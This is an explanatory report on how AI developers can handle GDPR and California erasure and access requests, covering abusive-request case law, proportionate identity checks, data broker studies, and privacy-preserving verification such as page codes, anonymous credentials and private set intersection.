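A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in the German town of Arnsberg. Thirteen days later he sent the optician an access request. The optician refused, citing reports, blog posts and lawyers' newsletters as evidence that he routinely signed up for companies' newsletters, sent access requests and then claimed compensation. He maintained that his request was legitimate and claimed at least €1,000 for the refusal. An identity check would not have helped the optician, because the man's identity was not in doubt.

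Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a controller refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC*, a local court asked the CJEU whether a person's first request to a company could be excessive, since the article gives repeated requests as its example. The CJEU ruled on 19 March 2026 that it can, if the controller demonstrates that the person made the request with an abusive intention, such as manufacturing a claim for compensation, and not to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful.

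A controller may cite public information that the person has made many access requests to different companies and followed them with compensation claims. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), lists other relevant circumstances: whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon afterwards they made the request, and how they behaved. The Arnsberg court then had to decide whether the man had acted abusively.

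The CJEU also limited compensation. People can claim for a breach of their right of access, including when the harm is losing control over their data or not knowing whether an organisation has processed it. But they must show that they actually suffered the harm and that their own conduct was not its determining cause. These limits may discourage serial claimants more than the power to refuse requests does, because they reduce the expected payout from engineering a refusal.

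The law firm DLA Piper, in *CJEU rules that a single DSAR can be refused as abusive* (2026), warns that the judgment is no general licence to refuse inconvenient data subject access requests (DSARs) and that abuse remains hard to prove. It advises companies that want to rely on the judgment to gather and document objective evidence of the requester's purpose. This is a problem for data minimisation, because to refuse a request as abusive, a developer would have to research the requester's past requests and lawsuits, and so build a file on someone who may have asked it to delete their data.

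It will often be simpler to do what the person asks. Someone who hopes for a refusal gains nothing if the developer deletes the data on time. Deletion is easy when the data is an account or a file in the training set. Removing something from a model's weights is much harder, so a developer who receives such a request might be more tempted to look for evidence of bad faith.

The judgment is about access requests, but its reasoning probably extends to erasure requests, because Article 12(5) covers both and, according to DLA Piper, the court relied on a general principle of EU law against abusing rights. A person who opens a chatbot account and demands erasure 13 days later looks somewhat like the man in Arnsberg. Ana does not, because she never gave the developer her data. Two of the court's circumstances, her reasons for providing the data and the time since she did so, have no obvious application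 to a post that the developer scraped. It would also not be abusive for her to mention that she will claim compensation if the developer refuses, because she wants the post gone, which is the purpose of the right.

### The proposed change to Article 12(5)

The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that would also have narrowed the definition of personal data, would change this rule. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission's draft would let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse their GDPR rights for purposes other than protecting personal data. A recital, which explains how to read the law, would lower the burden of proof to a "reasonable" standard, on the grounds that the controller has no influence over abusive conduct. Faegre Drinker sees a tension between this and the stricter approach in *Brillen Rottler*.

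The change has some merit. A small optician can hardly prove what a stranger intended, and in this case it had evidence only because other people had written about him. Under a lower standard, a company would also need to find out less about a requester before refusing.

However, honest people often make access requests for other purposes. Turki (2026) points out in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights as workers. The article also reports on a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The campaign group Liberties argues that the changes to Article 12 would make access more difficult. In 2023, the CJEU held that current law entitled a patient to a free first copy of dental records without giving a reason, even though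 the patient wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist.

A writer who is considering suing an AI developer for copyright infringement, for example, might ask whether it trained on her work. Her purpose is not data protection, but she isn't inventing a grievance. Whether her request counts as abuse would depend largely on how regulators and courts read the word "abuses". If a company could treat any purpose outside data protection as abuse, it could refuse the people with the strongest reasons to ask.

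Companies already fail many honest requesters. Di Martino and colleagues cite a study by Wong and colleagues, who exercised their GDPR rights with 230 organisations. After three months, 62 had not supplied the required data. There is no comparable figure for bad-faith requests, so it is hard to say they are the larger problem. A safer reform might keep the burden of proof where the court put it and rely on the limits on compensation to deal with people like the man in Arnsberg.

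The draft's abuse clause is aimed at access requests, so it would not directly give a developer a new reason to refuse erasure. It would still affect someone like Ana, who may need an access request to find out what there is to erase. The Omnibus is not yet law, so the standard in *Brillen Rottler* still applies.

### Requests drafted with AI

Language models make false requests easier to write. *From Shield to Sword* reports that ChatGPT, when asked for a persuasive email like those the study's attackers had sent, wrote one that was just as convincing. The trial was informal and the researchers judged the email themselves, but the result is plausible.

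Handling the replies was a bigger obstacle for an attacker than writing the emails, because the replies were unstructured and each organisation answered differently. The researchers therefore thought the method suited attacks on a few selected people and did not yet threaten the public on the scale of phishing, though they expected AI to change this. Current AI models can easily extract the useful details from hundreds of untidy emails, so developers should no longer count on this obstacle to protect them.

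Honest people benefit from the same tools. Ana may not know which of Article 17's six grounds fits her case, and a chatbot could help her write a request that a developer can act on. It could also remind her to leave out unnecessary details of her illness, although she would have to tell it something about the post to get this help. If the chatbot belongs to the developer she is complaining about, she may be giving that developer new data before she sends the request.

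Fluent or formulaic wording is a poor sign of abuse. People were using standard texts before chatbots became popular. One company told Di Martino and colleagues that about 10% of its access requests came through the same external tool. A developer that rejected requests because they looked AI-written would turn away honest people, and an impersonator could avoid rejection by rewriting the text.

The number of requests a person sends is also a poor sign of abuse. Ana cannot tell which companies scraped the forum, so she might sensibly have a chatbot send the same request to every large AI developer. In *Brillen Rottler*, the suspicious pattern was many access requests followed by claims for compensation, which is different from sending many requests because many companies may hold the same post.

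## How much proof of identity a developer may ask for

European law lets a developer demand a copy of Ana's passport to verify her request only in limited circumstances. Under California's rules, businesses must avoid collecting such data unless they need it. A developer might want a copy as a precaution, because many organisations have sent private data to impersonators.

### Reasonable doubt

Article 12(6) of the GDPR governs identity checks for requests under the rights of access and erasure and most other rights. If a controller has "reasonable doubts" about a requester's identity, it may ask for the additional information necessary to confirm it. The controller therefore needs a reason to doubt that particular requester, and the information it asks for must be able to resolve the doubt.

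The EDPB's Guidelines 01/2022 explain how to apply this. They are about access requests, but the EDPB's 2026 report on erasure describes them as especially relevant to interpreting Article 12, which covers both access and erasure requests.

The guidelines separate two tasks. Identification means finding out which data refer to a person, and authentication means confirming that the requester is that person. A bank does both at once when a customer logs in. With Ana they come apart: she could prove her name beyond any doubt, and the developer still wouldn't know whether the post was hers or the politician's. (A separate rule, Article 11, covers controllers that can show they are unable to identify anyone in their data.)

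Before asking for more information, the controller has to weigh the type of data, the nature and context of the request, and the damage an improper disclosure could cause. It should not ask for more than it originally needed to authenticate the person. A website that let someone sign up with just an email address would find it hard to justify demanding a passport when they want to leave. This limit helps less with scraped data, because the developer never authenticated Ana.

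Regulators have applied these principles to erasure. In a French case summarised by the EDPB, a company asked a customer for a scan of an identity document and a specimen signature. The customer said that neither had been needed to open the account. The company eventually erased the data without them, but the authority still found that it routinely demanded identity documents without any basis for reasonable doubt about the person's identity. The EDPB (2021) also describes an Irish case in which the controller's standard procedure for erasure required a copy of a national identity card. A man refused to send his, and the case ended in a reprimand.

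In *Feedbacks on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights*, Lauradoux and Santos (2022) complained that data protection authorities gave conflicting recommendations and themselves asked requesters for disproportionate or unnecessary documents.

### Copies of identity documents

Under the guidelines, a copy of an identity document is inappropriate proof unless it is necessary, suitable and in line with national law. Some EU countries restrict copying identity cards. Asking for a copy is disproportionate if the controller has already authenticated the person, for instance through a login.

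When a copy of an identity card is justified, the requester can usually cover most of it, including the photograph, serial number, nationality and machine-readable strip. The name, issuing authority and date of issue or expiry are generally enough, and the controller should tell people that they can hide the rest. The controller should delete the copy as soon as it has checked the document, or preferably make no copy and just note that it checked the card.

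The guidelines accept that asking for an identity document may be justified when an organisation handles health data or other data that could put someone at risk. Ana's post is about an illness, so the developer might try to use this to justify asking for her ID. The argument is much weaker for an erasure request than for an access request, because erasing the post doesn't disclose anything.

A controller may ask for a date of birth only if there is still a risk of mistaken identity and it already has a date to compare against. The developer has no date of birth for Ana. It may well have the politician's, which is probably public. Ana's would then show that she isn't the politician, but not that she wrote the post.

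The CNIL's test suits AI better. An organisation may ask for a supporting document only if it has reasonable doubts about whether *the data* belong to the requester. The document is meant to show that they do, and it doesn't have to be official. Evidence that Ana controls the forum account would help much more than her passport.

Whether a developer can reasonably doubt the sender's identity depends partly on what the request asks for. Suppose Ana sends the three web addresses where her post appears and asks the developer to delete the copies. A stranger would have little obvious reason to do this. If someone instead writes from an unfamiliar address and asks for everything the developer has on Ana, the sender may be a stranger trying to get her data. The developer could reasonably doubt the access request and accept the erasure request, even if both arrived on the same day from the same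 address.

### Two or three data points in California

California's more detailed regulations require a business to compare what the requester provides with what it already has, or use an outside verification service, before asking for anything more. The California Privacy Protection Agency tells the business to consider how sensitive and valuable the data is, how much harm an unauthorised disclosure or deletion would do, how likely fraudsters are to want the data, and how easily someone could fake the proof.

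For people without a password-protected account, there are two levels of certainty:

- **Reasonable certainty**, which a business might reach by matching at least two reliable data points. It needs this to tell someone which categories of data it holds about them.
- **Reasonably high certainty**, which might take three matching pieces of information and a signed declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the requester is the person concerned. It needs this to disclose the data itself.

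Deletion can require either level, depending on how sensitive the data is and how much harm an unauthorised deletion could do. The lower level may be enough for browsing history, while family photographs may call for the higher one.

The sensitivity of the data is a poor guide to how much proof a developer should ask for before deleting it. For access requests, more sensitive data usually means more harm if the business gives it to the wrong person. For deletion requests, a mistake can do less harm when the data is more sensitive. Ana's post about her illness is very sensitive, but deleting it by mistake would hardly hurt her, whereas photographs of a birthday party are not very sensitive but may be irreplaceable. If a developer set its checks by sensitivity alone, people would face the strictest checks for the data they most want deleted.

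Matching also works badly for public data. Ana's post contains her name, her username and the name of her illness, so anyone who has read it could supply three matching details. The regulations count only data points that the business has found to be reliable for verification, and these wouldn't qualify. If there is no reasonable way to verify a requester, as may be the case for a lot of scraped text, the business has to tell the requester so and explain why. If it has no reasonable method for any requester, it must also say so in its privacy policy. Either way, it must look for a method again at least every 12 months.

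A business also can't charge the requester for verification, and it can require a notarised statement only if it pays for the notarisation. It can use any new information it collects for the check only for verification, security or fraud prevention, and must delete it as soon as practical after processing the request, except for records it has to keep.

California also prohibits any identity check when someone tells a business to stop selling their data. The business may ask for a name but not for a photograph of the person with their driving licence, presumably because a false opt-out does little harm. A request to keep someone's details out of a chatbot's answers is fairly similar, at least if the developer can easily undo the change.

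### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI lets people ask it to keep their personal data out of ChatGPT's answers, whether or not they have an account. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* told them to provide:

- the personal details that appear in the answers, such as a name, email address or phone number;
- links to the chats in which they appear;
- detailed reasons for removing them;
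- a government-issued ID or alternative proof of identity;
- a contact email address.

Requiring proof from everyone is hard to reconcile with Article 12(6), because OpenAI can't have a specific reason to doubt someone who has not yet written to it. In OpenAI's defence, it has never dealt with many of these people, and even a login proves only that the requester controls a ChatGPT account, not that they are the person ChatGPT is describing. A passport doesn't prove that either, unless the name is rare.

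OpenAI also reviews the substance of each request. It considers whether the person has a public role, whether the information is accurate and still relevant, how sensitive it is, and whether the public has an interest in it. Both the politician and someone impersonating the politician to hide a scandal would have to pass this review, so it probably prevents more wrongful removals than the ID requirement does.

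Ana would have a fairly strong case in such a review because she is a private person and the post about her health is old. But she would first have to send OpenAI her name, her email address, proof of identity, links to chats about her illness and an explanation of why the answers bother her. The help page does not state whether she can cover parts of her ID or how long OpenAI keeps it, although the request form may. Other developers may ask for more or less.

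### What data brokers ask for

Data brokers collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, so they are in much the same position as a developer that scrapes the web. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one researcher at the University of California, Irvine set out to send an access request to all 543 brokers on California's official register. The team removed duplicates, brokers with broken websites and others that the researcher could not properly contact, which left 454.

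Only 57% of them replied. Most of those said they held no data on the researcher, and just 22 supplied any. Five of the 22 returned only details they had probably taken from the request, such as the researcher's name and email address.

The researcher still had to identify themselves to every broker. Nearly all wanted a name and an email address, 192 wanted all or part of a home address, and 103 wanted a phone number. Some asked for information most people would struggle to find, such as a mobile phone's advertising identifier. Forty-five asked for sensitive information, including Social Security numbers, copies of identity documents and selfies. Of six brokers that received a full Social Security number, four never responded. Another broker replied that it had no data and wrote of the researcher's name and email address, "we never had this information until receiving it in your email below".

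Four brokers added the researcher to their marketing lists, which the CCPA forbids. One broker asked for seven pieces of identifying information, some of them sensitive, then sent the researcher's car insurance records along with seven of the eight characters of a housemate's driving licence number. The strict identity check did not prevent this, because the requester was genuine and the broker made the mistake in its reply.

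Van Kempen and colleagues conclude that brokers must choose between asking for more data, which identifies people more accurately, and asking for less, which makes impersonation easier. This is true when a broker has records to compare the data with, but most of those that replied had none, so the extra details could not have helped them identify anyone. They could have searched for the name and email address first and asked for more only if they found something. One drawback is that asking for more would then reveal that the broker had found a match, which might matter for some brokers, but much less for an AI developer.

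The study involved one person, whose experience may not be typical, and the team could not confirm that brokers claiming to have no data were telling the truth. The researchers also avoided deletion requests, because a broker could promise to delete whatever it found without showing that it had looked. But some brokers used a single form for access and deletion, so they may well have asked for the same proof in both cases.

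### Strict checks and light ones

Developers have good reason to be strict about access requests, because a mistaken disclosure can't be undone. A firm rule also protects staff from the kind of persuasion that worked in the impersonation experiments.

A strict rule also harms people, mostly honest ones. They must hand over more data, some of which the company may lose or misuse, and some people will abandon their requests. This harm is easy to overlook because people don't complain to a regulator about every request they abandon. The EDPB's erasure report doesn't list identity checks among the recurring problems, but its findings rest on answers from controllers, who may not know why someone stopped replying after being asked for a passport.

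A strict rule for checking identity can still be inaccurate. A developer could require evidence connected to the data instead of an identity document, and staff could apply that rule just as consistently.

A developer has a much stronger case for strict identity checks when erasure means deleting an account than when it means deleting a scraped copy of a post that is still online.

### When a check is worth its cost

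A simple calculation makes this comparison easier. Let *p* be the share of requests that are false, *s* the share of false requests that the check stops, and *H* the harm of granting one. The check is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *H* > the cost of the check per request.

The burden includes the developer's time, the requester's time and the risk of collecting more personal data. Harm and burden can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

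Suppose that 1% of requests are false, and that an identity check stops 80% of the false ones but imposes a burden equal to 1.5 units of harm on each request. If wrongly granting an access request does 1,000 units of harm, the check prevents an average of 8 units per request and is clearly worthwhile. If wrongly granting an erasure request does 20 units of harm, the check prevents an average of only 0.16 units per request, and its burden is more than nine times the harm it prevents.

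The result for access is fairly robust. With the other values unchanged, the check remains worthwhile unless fewer than about one request in 530 is false. The result for erasure is also hard to overturn by changing *p* alone, since more than 9% of requests would have to be false. At the original 1%, even a perfect check would not be worthwhile for erasure unless the harm were greater. The check becomes worthwhile if the harm exceeds 187.5 units.

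| Request | *p* | *s* | *H* | Harm prevented | Worth 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, ordinary case | 1% | 80% | 1,000 | 8 | Yes |
| Erasure of a scraped post | 1% | 80% | 20 | 0.16 | No |
| Erasure of an account with the only copy of years of chats | 1% | 80% | 300 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Erasure of accurate information about the politician before an election | 5% | 80% | 500 | 20 | Yes |
| Access to Ana's data, with a passport as the only check | 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | No |

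A developer can justify asking for proof of identity before erasing a politician's data, even where it couldn't for a private person, because more people have a motive to send a false request and the public loses more if one succeeds. But the check doesn't protect the public if the politician makes the request personally.

The last row reverses the result for access. The harm is as large as before, but a passport does little to tell namesakes apart. The developer needs better evidence before sending out her medical history, and should refuse the access request if it can't get any.

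A developer should also judge each additional piece of proof by what it adds. If a message to the email address on an account already stops 60% of false requests, and a passport copy would raise this to 80%, the passport adds only 20 percentage points. That would prevent 2 units of harm per access request, not much more than the 1.5 units of harm that asking for the passport causes, and only 0.04 units per erasure request.

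The burden of the check is not fixed either, because it includes what honest people lose if they give up. Suppose 5% of honest requesters abandon an erasure request worth 10 units to each of them. That loss accounts for 0.5 of the check's 1.5 units. For people in Ana's position, erasure might be worth 200 units. The same dropout rate would then mean a loss of about 10 units per request, bringing the check's total burden to 11. The trouble with requiring stricter checks for deleting sensitive data is that the sensitivity can increase the burden of the check far more than it increases the harm of a mistake.

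*p* is the hardest value to estimate. One company that Di Martino and colleagues interviewed had received between 100 and 200 access requests and noticed two impersonators, so 1% is at least plausible for access. This is very weak evidence, and there is no similar figure for erasure.

Most organisations get too few erasure requests to work out for themselves how often requests are false. The majority of the controllers in the EDPB's report had received no erasure requests in two years, and about 70% received fewer than 10 a year. At 10 a year, a controller would need about 30 years without a false request to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, assuming it could recognise every false request. Of the 23 controllers in the Bulgarian part of the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026), 14 received no erasure requests in 2024, but three received more than 500. A large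 AI developer's volume is probably closer to that of those three, so it could learn something from its own records.

Measuring *s* is easier. The EDPB mentions that some controllers send their staff fake requests as training. A developer could do the same with invented people, including a few namesakes, and count how many fake requests each check stops. It could also count how many real requesters stop replying when it asks for identification. Neither measurement requires new personal data.

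## Proving a request is genuine without new personal data

The developer can erase Ana's post without knowing who she is, but it may need evidence that the requester wrote the post. A passport doesn't provide that evidence, because Ana shares her name with the politician.

Lauradoux (2022), in *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?*, argues that a controller can't trust evidence it did not know about before the request. If a stranger supplies a phone number and then answers a call to it, this proves only that the stranger has that phone. Good evidence connects the requester to something already in the data, such as an email address, a username or a web page, so it adds very little to what the developer holds.

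If a request raises reasonable doubts, the developer has several ways to resolve them that don't involve a copy of a passport.

### Accounts and email addresses

For chat records and other account data, a login is usually enough. The developer learns only that someone with the password wants the data erased, and it can keep just a log entry. Logins also performed well in the first Belgian impersonation experiment.

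A login doesn't prove that a request is genuine if someone has stolen the password or shares the account. To guard against this, the developer could notify the account's email address and wait a few days before deleting anything. Logging in through Google or a similar company lets that company see which services a person uses (Slamanig, 2025, *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*). Making Ana open an account for her request wouldn't help verify it, because a new account has no connection to an old forum post.

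If the data includes an email address, the developer can send a one-time code to it and ask the requester to return the code. With a six-digit code and five attempts, someone guessing has a 1 in 200,000 chance of success. The developer needs to store the code only until it expires. Receiving a message that appears to come from the address is not enough proof, because a sender's address is easy to forge. Lauradoux lists this forgery among the tricks that worked in earlier impersonation studies.

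An emailed code reaches the wrong person if a former partner can still read the inbox, or if the provider has reassigned an abandoned address. But if a stranger makes the request, the message alerts the real owner. The message shouldn't mention what the data is about, in case someone else in the household reads it.

### A code on the source page

Ana's post doesn't contain an email address, but it does have a web address and a username. The developer can check whether the requester controls them:

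1. Ana sends the address of the post.
2. The developer replies with a long random code that works only for her request.
3. She adds the code to the post or to her forum profile.
4. The developer loads the page, finds the code and records that the check succeeded. Ana can then remove it.

Companies that issue security certificates for websites use a similar way to check that an applicant controls a site. The developer learns that the requester controls the username without learning a date of birth or document number, and can then delete the code.

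The code has to be somewhere that only the account holder can write, since anyone can reply to a forum thread. It also has to be tied to one request, or a reader could copy it from the page and use it. A random string would draw less attention to the post than a sentence such as "I am asking this company to erase my post". But because the string doesn't show its purpose, an impersonator could start a request, receive a code and trick Ana into posting it, perhaps by pretending to be a forum moderator. For a post about an illness, the random string is probably better, along with a warning in the developer's instructions never to post a code that someone else has sent.

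Ana can't edit the two sites that copied her post. She shouldn't have to, because once she has shown that the original is hers, the developer can compare the copies with it.

BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, relied on the same kind of link. Its dataset The Stack contains source code from GitHub, where each project's address includes its owner's username. Programmers could look up their username in an online tool, then request removal on GitHub from that account. GitHub's login served as the identity check, so BigCode didn't need anyone's legal name. These requests are public, though, which matters less for code than it would for Ana's illness. The method also misses code that others have copied into their own projects.

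Controlling the page helps only people who published the data themselves. If a newspaper reports on the politician, an editor controls the page, and that control is not evidence of the politician's rights. A false statement like the one ChatGPT made about Arve Hjalmar Holmen may not come from any page.

### Documents and agents

A redacted document can help if the data already includes something that appears on it. Suppose a scraped customer list gives a name and a date of birth. The requester could show an identity card on a video call with everything but those two details covered, and an employee could note that both matched. The developer would see the requester's face unless the camera showed only the card, but it wouldn't need to record the call.

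Covering most of an identity card also hides features that make it hard to forge. Lauradoux argues that checking an identity document can protect against even a government forger if the controller already has a photograph or other biometric of the person, meets them face to face, and has trained its staff to spot fakes. An AI developer will rarely meet all three conditions, and collecting photographs or other biometrics to meet the first would defeat the purpose of avoiding new personal data.

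An authorised agent is a person or organisation that makes the request on someone else's behalf. A lawyer or a privacy group could check Ana's evidence and send the developer only the three web addresses and a statement that it has checked them. The agent would then see personal data that the developer doesn't, so Ana benefits only if she trusts the agent more than the developer. An agent with weak checks can also make impersonation easier. Lauradoux cites Tapmydata, an app that could send requests to 1,400 controllers for anyone who registered an email address and uploaded a scanned passport. An impersonator with a forged passport could have used the app to send those requests in someone else's name.

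### Credentials that reveal one fact

Cryptography lets people prove a fact from an official document without showing the document. Slamanig describes three roles: an issuer, such as a state; a user, who holds a credential; and a verifier, who wants to check something. The credential is a list of attributes, such as name, date of birth and nationality, that the issuer signs digitally with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing the list invalidates the signature.

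If the user has to show the whole list each time, this protects privacy no better than a passport. One solution uses a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, but calculating the input from the string is impractical. The issuer adds a random number, called a salt, to each attribute, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The user can then reveal one attribute and its salt, and the verifier can check that they produce one of the signed hashes. The other attributes stay hidden. This is called selective disclosure, and a credential that allows it is called an attribute-based credential.

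However, the user still shows the same signature every time, so verifiers can tell it is the same person. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A standard example is proving that one knows a secret number *x*. Everyone knows a prime *p*, a base *g* and the value *y*, which is the remainder when *g<sup>x</sup>* is divided by *p*. If the numbers are large enough, nobody can practically calculate *x* from *y*.

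1. The user picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *g<sup>r</sup>*.
2. The verifier sends back a random number *c*.
3. The user sends *s* = *r* + *cx*.
4. The verifier checks that *g<sup>s</sup>* = *t* × *y<sup>c</sup>*.

With toy numbers, let *p* = 23, *g* = 2 and *x* = 7, so *y* = 13. If *r* = 5 and *c* = 3, then *t* = 9 and *s* = 26. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so the user can reduce *s* to 4, its remainder after division by 11. The verifier calculates 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 and checks that 9 × 13<sup>3</sup> also leaves a remainder of 16 after division by 23.

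A user who could answer two different values of *c* for the same *t* could calculate *x* from the two answers, so someone who doesn't know *x* can at best prepare for one value and hope. And the exchange doesn't give *x* away, because the verifier could have produced an identical-looking record alone, by choosing *s* and *c* first and working out the *t* that fits. In an anonymous credential, the secret includes the issuer's signature. The user proves that they have a valid signature on a list containing, say, a certain name, without showing the signature or the rest of the list. (Researchers have also proposed zero-knowledge proofs that a developer has removed data, which is a separate use.)

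Revealing only the necessary attributes helps less with erasure than with proving one's age. Slamanig points out that users are hidden only among people who could reveal the same attributes. Someone who proves they are over 18 stays hidden among millions, but a request about one person's data has to single that person out. The main benefit for erasure is therefore that the developer doesn't see attributes it doesn't need.

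### Independent identity providers

Hansen and Büttner (2024), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Authentication for Data Subject Rights Enforcement*, designed a system that uses such credentials for access and erasure requests. It adds an identity provider that is independent of the controller and checks the credentials. In their main version, a request goes as follows:

1. The person's phone sends a request that specifies the right and the data it concerns.
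2. The controller asks for a set of attributes. It asks everyone for the same set, because a tailored list would show an impersonator what is in the record.
3. The controller compares the attributes with its data and forwards them to the identity provider.
4. The identity provider replies yes or no, without identifying any attribute that failed. An impersonator therefore can't correct wrong guesses one at a time.

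In another version, the identity provider makes the comparison and notifies the person's phone. This suits people who don't trust the controller, and it could serve people with no digital identity. But the identity provider learns more, so it needs strict auditing.

In one example, a customer proves the address and date of birth on their identity card, and a shop matches these to an order number without seeing the rest of the card. A member of a shared streaming account could make a request without revealing which member they were.

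The second step would be a problem for an AI developer. A shop knows which attributes its records can contain, but scraped web pages can contain almost anything, so a developer using a uniform list would have to ask every requester for nearly everything. The developer could instead ask only for attributes that appear on the page the requester has identified. If the page is public, this reveals nothing that an impersonator couldn't already read.

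Hansen and Büttner also leave open how many matching attributes are enough. If 1,000 people share a name, a date of birth will usually single out one of them, since there are about 29,000 dates in 80 years. This works only if the data includes a date of birth to compare. Smaller problems include different spellings of the same name and people from outside Europe who have no European digital identity. Hansen and Büttner also had not tested an implementation of the system.

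### The EU wallet at the end of 2026

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is supposed to put such credentials on people's phones. EU law requires every member state to offer one by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had done so. In early December, a Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) said that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on certification requirements. Using the wallet will be optional, so developers will need another method even after it launches.

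The first wallets will offer selective disclosure but probably not zero-knowledge proofs. A design by Germany's interior ministry (BMI) includes selective disclosure and pseudonyms, and would let the wallet limit which data a company can request, but it omits zero-knowledge proofs. In the current EU design, each wallet gets a batch of credentials and uses each one only once, so that companies can't recognise a repeated signature. This prevents two companies from linking a person's visits, but the issuer and a company can still link them by pooling their records. Lehmann, a cryptographer, therefore concludes that the design falls short of what the EU law requires. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports similar warnings from digital rights groups that the wallet could make people easier to track.

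Bormann and Lehmann (2026) give two reasons for the omission in *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets*. First, the wallet may use only standardised cryptography, and for official identity credentials that cryptography must be on an approved EU list. Second, the wallet must tie these credentials to a secure chip in the phone, and such chips support only one older type of signature. Zero-knowledge proofs would be fast enough, taking roughly 10 milliseconds with the simplest option and about 400 with those that work with existing chips. Two of the options that work with existing chips are being considered for a second version of the wallet.

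Even the second version would barely help Ana, because no state issues credentials for forum usernames. The wallet would work better for the politician, whose date of birth is public and probably already in the training set. The developer could check a name and date of birth against the wallet, and neither Ana nor an impersonator could pass that check without the politician's phone.

### California's deletion platform

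California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) lets residents send one erasure request to every registered data broker, and most of these companies never check who sent it. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) counted more than 600 brokers and 325,000 requesters by July. Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August.

The state first checks that the person lives in California. According to Mahoney (2026), who presented the system to Vermont's legislature for CalPrivacy, the state's identity service removes personal details from this check and passes DROP only a yes or no. The person then enters identifiers, which DROP hashes immediately. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* describes six lists of hashes: email addresses, phone numbers, mobile advertising identifiers, identifiers of internet-connected televisions, names with dates of birth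 and ZIP codes, and names with vehicle identification numbers.

At least every 45 days, each broker downloads the lists that fit its data, converts its own records to the same format, hashes them and looks for matches. If an identifier matches one person, the broker deletes that person's data. If it matches several people, the broker must stop selling all of those people's data but doesn't have to delete it. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) sets out these rules in *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, which also forbids brokers to contact people to verify their requests. This spares people from identifying themselves to each broker separately, as the University of California researcher had to.

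Living in California doesn't prove that someone owns a particular phone number, so the agency may verify the identifiers as well. Fox Rothschild's *What the CPPA Has to Say About the Delete Act* (2025) reports that the agency planned to use multi-factor authentication, which typically means sending a code. That works for a phone number but not a vehicle identification number. The agency also refused to automatically protect brokers who delete data in good faith after a request that turns out to be unauthorised.

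DROP asks people for a lot of data, and CalPrivacy recommends adding optional identifiers to improve the chance of a match. One member of the public objected that including dates of birth would spread more personal data than people expect. In its *FSOR Appendix A- Summaries and Responses to 45-Day Comments*, the agency replied that brokers often use dates of birth to identify people, and that brokers receive only hashes of the types of data they already collect.

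### How little a hash can hide

CalPrivacy's description of hashing as "a form of encryption" is misleading. Reading encrypted data requires a key, but anyone can attack a hash by guessing inputs, hashing each guess and comparing the results, so the protection depends on how many possible inputs there are to try.

CalPrivacy's *Working with the data* publishes the rule for hashing phone numbers, which is to apply SHA-256, a standard hash function, to the last ten digits. The rule doesn't add a salt or a secret key. Ten digits allow 10 billion combinations, and a modern graphics card can easily calculate a billion hashes a second.

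| Hashed identifier | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| Date of birth in the past 100 years and ZIP code, for a known name | 3.7 billion | 4 seconds |
| Mobile advertising identifier | up to 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | over 10<sup>20</sup> years |

Hashing every possible phone number once would be enough to decode the whole list. Using the same salt for every entry would not stop a broker, because the broker would need the salt to hash its own records. The advertising identifiers are safe from guessing, but a company that already has a list of them can hash that list and compare the results.

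This matters most for people the broker has no record of. If an entry matches none of its records, the broker must still keep the entry and check new data against it before selling that data. So a person who asks 600 companies to delete their data may give some of those companies a phone number they didn't have. The California Privacy Protection Agency forbids brokers to use the lists for any other purpose, but hashing adds little to that legal protection.

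### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. DROP doesn't use it, but a similar platform could. Suppose the agency has a secret number *a* and a broker has a secret number *b*. They first use a public rule to convert each phone number into a value *h*, using the same kind of arithmetic as in the zero-knowledge proof.

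1. The agency sends the broker *h<sup>a</sup>* for each requester, and the broker raises it to the power *b*.
2. The broker sends the agency *h<sup>b</sup>* for each of its own records. The agency raises it to the power *a* and returns it.
3. The broker compares the two sets of results.

The order of the powers makes no difference, so a phone number on both lists gives the same result, *h<sup>ab</sup>*. The broker can't test all 10 billion possible numbers on its own, because it needs the agency's help with every guess. It could submit guesses as if they were its own records, but the agency can limit how many records it submits. A limit of 100 million would let the broker test only 1% of the possible numbers.

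The broker could store the unmatched values for later checks without being able to read them. However, the agency would have to take part whenever a broker collected new data, and both sides would need more computing power. The method also does not show that a requester is entitled to make the request, so the agency would still need to verify the identifiers.

An AI developer could use hashing or private set intersection to compare requests with email addresses and phone numbers in its training set. Ana's post contains no email address or phone number, so sending her three web addresses would work better.

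### When the proof is missing or false

Some people have no smartphone or digital identity, and some don't want a government app. If a developer accepted only wallets, it would deny these people a right that the law gives to everyone. It would also exclude many people outside the EU whose data it holds.

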